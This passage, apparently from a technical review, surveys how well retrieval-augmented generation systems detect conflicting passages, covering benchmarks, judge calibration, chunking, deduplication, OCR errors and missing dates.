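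The training labels are indirect, because they come from ConflictQA, a context-memory dataset, and mark opposite answers to one question as a conflict. Without retraining, the classifier had an F1 of 83.4% on pairs from AmbigQA, but part of that score may come from detecting different answers that are all correct.

The comparison of answers includes two simpler ways of handling conflicts. The NLI filter uses DeBERTa-v3-base to find contradictory pairs of passages, then bases its answer on a consistent subset. The single-prompt method uses one GPT-4o-mini call to find, classify and resolve the conflicts. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o graded as correct.

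| Method | ConflictQA | Inserted conflicts | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| NLI filter | 57.8% | 61.5% | 55.1% |
| Single prompt | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

These gains are larger than those from the upload check, but they depend partly on the step that decides which source to trust. With the inserted conflicts, removing the detector lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 54.8%. Keeping the detector but removing the trust step lowered it to 58.2%, so detection without that step added only 3.4 points. The NLI filter's lower scores are hard to interpret, because it may correctly find a conflict and then discard the passage with the right answer.

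Part of ConflictRAG's lead over the single prompt may come from its format. When Wang and colleagues removed the system's notes about conflicts before grading, its scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points, but it still led by at least 3.1 points.

They also propose a composite measure, the Conflict-Aware RAG Score:

CARS = 0.35 × correctness + 0.25 × detection F1 + 0.25 × resolution + 0.15 × source fidelity

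The measure gives a system without a detector zero for detection, however good its answers are. On ConflictQA, ConflictRAG scores 0.705 and ordinary RAG 0.221. Better answers account for only 0.07 of that 0.48 gap (0.35 × (0.689 − 0.492)). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours systems with conflict modules and use it only for diagnosis. The measure is a poor basis for deciding whether a system needs such a module.

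### Confidence that carries no information

A cascade or a review queue needs a confidence score that is lower when the verdict is wrong. Zahweh and colleagues set a low threshold because they considered a missed conflict worse than an unnecessary review, but the threshold never rejected a verdict on FEVER or SICK. Rewriting the upload judge's prompt is therefore the only way to make it stricter or more lenient.

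Other models are also overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o, a larger model used as a judge, mostly gave confidence between 90% and 100%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

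The probability that a model assigns to its answer token is another possible score, but many providers don't reveal it. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that it can be nearly useless even when available. When GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdicts as structured data, at least 99.4% of these probabilities were above 0.999. On FEVER, the probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing.

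VERDI instead examines the reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict. It measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A small statistical model, fitted to verdicts already marked right or wrong, combines these measures with simple features such as the length of the reasoning. The AUROC rose to 0.737 on FEVER and was 0.910 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In three factual checks on text generated at Indeed, a job-search company, a score of this kind flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts for human review, and these included 71% to 88% of the errors.

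VERDI looks for verdicts that contradict the judge's own reasoning. Nobody has tried it on conflicts between retrieved passages, but it seems well suited to the upload judge's typical miss, in which the judge writes "the names differ" and then returns "no conflict".

### Conflicts lost before any model sees them

Most of the documents in these trials were clean text with inserted conflicts. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system in use at a US police department, whose policy documents, about 84 in all, form nearly 20,000 chunks. One version compares each chunk with its nearest neighbours in an embedding search. A slower version first reduces one document to a list of individual requirements, then compares the whole list with every section of another document.

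The benchmark has 302 pairs of real sections, 26 of which conflict. In one conflicting pair, one section says the annual refresher course lasts two hours and the other says four. Language models assigned most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. The table shows the share of conflicts that each version detected.

| Version | Given the pair | Has to find the pair |
|---|---|---|
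| Nearest neighbours | 73.1% | 41.8% |
| Every requirement against every section | 88.5% | 61.5% |

The 41.8% is estimated by multiplying the judge's recall by the search's recall on only 14 conflicts. All four figures are rough because there are so few cases, but having to find the pair causes a large loss for both versions.

Software faults, rather than language models, caused most of the loss in the slower version's first full run. Of 127 pairs that were conflicting, redundant or similar, 67 disappeared before any model compared them. Parts of split PDFs had overwritten one another's chunks, and the software had dropped short chunks and cut off batches of extracted requirements. Repairing these faults raised recall over the three types from 26.0% to 35.4%, and two later changes raised it to 47.2%. The faults produced no error messages, and Baker and colleagues found them only by tracing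 each missing pair back through the system, which requires already knowing which pairs should be there.

Precision was low even when the system received the right pairs. Of the 57 conflicts it flagged, 23 were real (40.4%). Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would fall to about 6% if conflicts were a tenth as common as in the benchmark. They accept the low precision because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm quickly but never sees a missed conflict.

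### Chunk boundaries

A chunk boundary can create a false alarm by separating a rule from its exception. Sami and colleagues found that restoring the surrounding clauses removed most of these false alarms for GPT-5.1, but the best amount of context depends on the model and the documents. On the university's regulations, widening the window from one clause to ten on each side raised Llama 4 Maverick's precision from 37.7% to 72.2% but made almost no difference for Mistral Large.

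*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) found the same kind of error in rules for how an AI model should behave. Simply asking a language model for inconsistencies produced 221 reports, of which 3 held up. The paper's own method requires a case in which two rules clash, an argument that nothing satisfies both, and an argument that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the clash. It produced 13 reports, of which 5 held up.

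Letting the judge fetch its own context has worked less well. When Baker and colleagues tried this on their 302 pairs, it corrected 24 verdicts and made 24 correct ones wrong. Irrelevant neighbouring text sometimes led the judge to report a conflict in an unrelated pair. Sami and colleagues' version with search tools had an F1 of 69.0% on the local-government policies, compared with 84.0% for the fixed window. They suspect that the extra material helped the model explain away real conflicts.

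A passage boundary can also separate a sentence from the name of its subject, so a system may compare statements about different people or things. When Chen and colleagues compared FEVER claims with sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages, an NLI model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, even for true claims.

Large chunks also make conflicts harder to find. If a chunk contains the conflicting rule and several unrelated ones, its embedding reflects all of them, and the search may rank it below chunks that only discuss the same topic. Headers, preambles and revision histories make this worse. When Sami and colleagues left such text in their university collection, the search placed a correct clause in the top 20 for 20% of the planted contradictions. After they removed it, the figure rose to 74%.

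Zahweh and colleagues skip pairs from the same file, so their system can't find contradictions within a document. Of the 100 contradictions that Sami and colleagues planted in the local-government policies, 51 were of this kind.

None of these trials tested the same detector on the same documents split in different places. Baker and colleagues also have no figure for how often their software places section boundaries correctly. So although the trials measure the effect of surrounding context well, they don't show how much the placement of boundaries matters.

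### Near-duplicates and revisions

Zahweh and colleagues' upload judge raised few false alarms on unchanged copies. When Baker and colleagues tested their slower version on 57 pairs of redundant sections, 33 of them exact copies, it labelled none as a conflict. The greater risk is that software mistakes a revised passage for a copy and removes it.

*Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang, 2026) compares several filters that delete redundant chunks before indexing. One deletes a chunk if its cosine similarity to a stored chunk is above 0.8, and removed 8.4% of the chunks in the test. Another deletes a chunk if it contains exactly the same named entities as a stored one, and removed 6.4%. The entity filter would keep both passages if they conflict by giving different names, but it could delete "No lorries may cross the Harwick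 Bridge" if the collection already contained "Lorries may cross the Harwick Bridge". The test used ordinary Wikipedia passages and measured storage, speed and retrieval quality, so it doesn't show how many conflicts such filters remove.

A system can also keep both passages but not compare them. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that prepares research findings for clinicians and looks for contradictions only between claims with a cosine similarity from 0.5 up to 0.8. The system treats more similar claims as duplicates, even if they report opposite effects. A trial result and its corrected version could easily be similar enough to count as duplicates.

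Company archives make similarity thresholds harder to set. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) sampled documents from a real software company and found that their average cosine similarity to their ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages. The embedding model differs from Zahweh and colleagues', so the values aren't directly comparable, but a cut-off of 0.55 might exclude very little in such an archive. In the PDF test, fewer than one pair per chunk reached the upload judge. The system allows up to 30, so the judge could have many times more pairs to check in a company archive.

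*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* has 20 questions about near-duplicate documents with changed facts in an invented company's files. Keyword search found 82.5% of the documents needed to answer them, and embedding search found 55.0%, though 20 questions are too few for a firm comparison. A detector that runs after retrieval can't report a conflict if only one of the conflicting documents is retrieved.

Revisions also make it hard to track whether a collection is improving. An edit can change a chunk's nearest neighbours, so the next check may omit a known conflict that nobody has fixed and include other pairs for the first time. Baker and colleagues therefore use the slower, exhaustive version of the check to confirm repairs.

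### Scanning errors

Zahweh and colleagues produced their PDFs from digital text, so their trial included no scanned pages. Scans could add errors from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns page images into text. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on 9,481 facts from 859 financial pages. The best system preserved 97.2% of the facts and the worst 65.7%. One system, MinerU2.5, got 98.8% of the numbers right but only 54.1% of the currency symbols and units. If OCR drops "thousand" from one report and "million" from another, two conflicting amounts can look the same.

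Suppose two scanned documents state the same fact, and each scan preserves it with 97.2% probability. If the errors are independent, at least one copy is wrong in 1 − 0.972² ≈ 5.5% of cases. Some of these errors would be omissions, which can hide a conflict but not create one. The rest would look like contradictions and could easily outnumber the real ones.

Some misreadings are hard to spot because the result looks plausible. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read a clearly printed growth figure of +11% as 112%. If another document gave the figure as 11%, a detector would correctly report a conflict between the extracted texts, even though the original pages agree.

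OCR can also change a document's meaning while reading every character correctly. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out a 90-day delivery deadline and replaced it with 60 days. The software dropped the strikethrough, so the extracted clause contained both deadlines, and the answering model attributed the contradiction to poor drafting. Across documents whose formatting carries meaning, text recognition averaged 82.9%, but answer accuracy averaged 52.8%.

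These studies measure the accuracy of transcriptions or answers. None of them tested a conflict detector on both scanned text and a correct transcription of the same pages, so the number of false alarms and missed conflicts that scanning causes is unknown.

### Missing dates

A date on a title page applies to the whole document, but most chunks don't contain it. Without the date, an old price and a new one look like a contradiction. But a judge that requires both claims to cover the same period may miss a real conflict by wrongly treating the periods as different.

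ConflictRAG settles the conflicts it labels as temporal by favouring the newest source. It takes dates from the file's metadata or has a language model extract them from the text. It recognised temporal conflicts better than any other type, with an F1 of 82.3%, but Wang and colleagues did not test it with the dates removed. *VersionRAG* (2025) records the source document and version of every chunk, which would let a detector distinguish a replaced rule from a competing one, but only if somebody knows the version when the file enters the collection.

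Missing dates are the least studied of these problems. None of the trials covered here measured how they affect false alarms or missed conflicts. A simple experiment would be to run a detector on the same dated pairs with and without their dates and count how many verdicts change.
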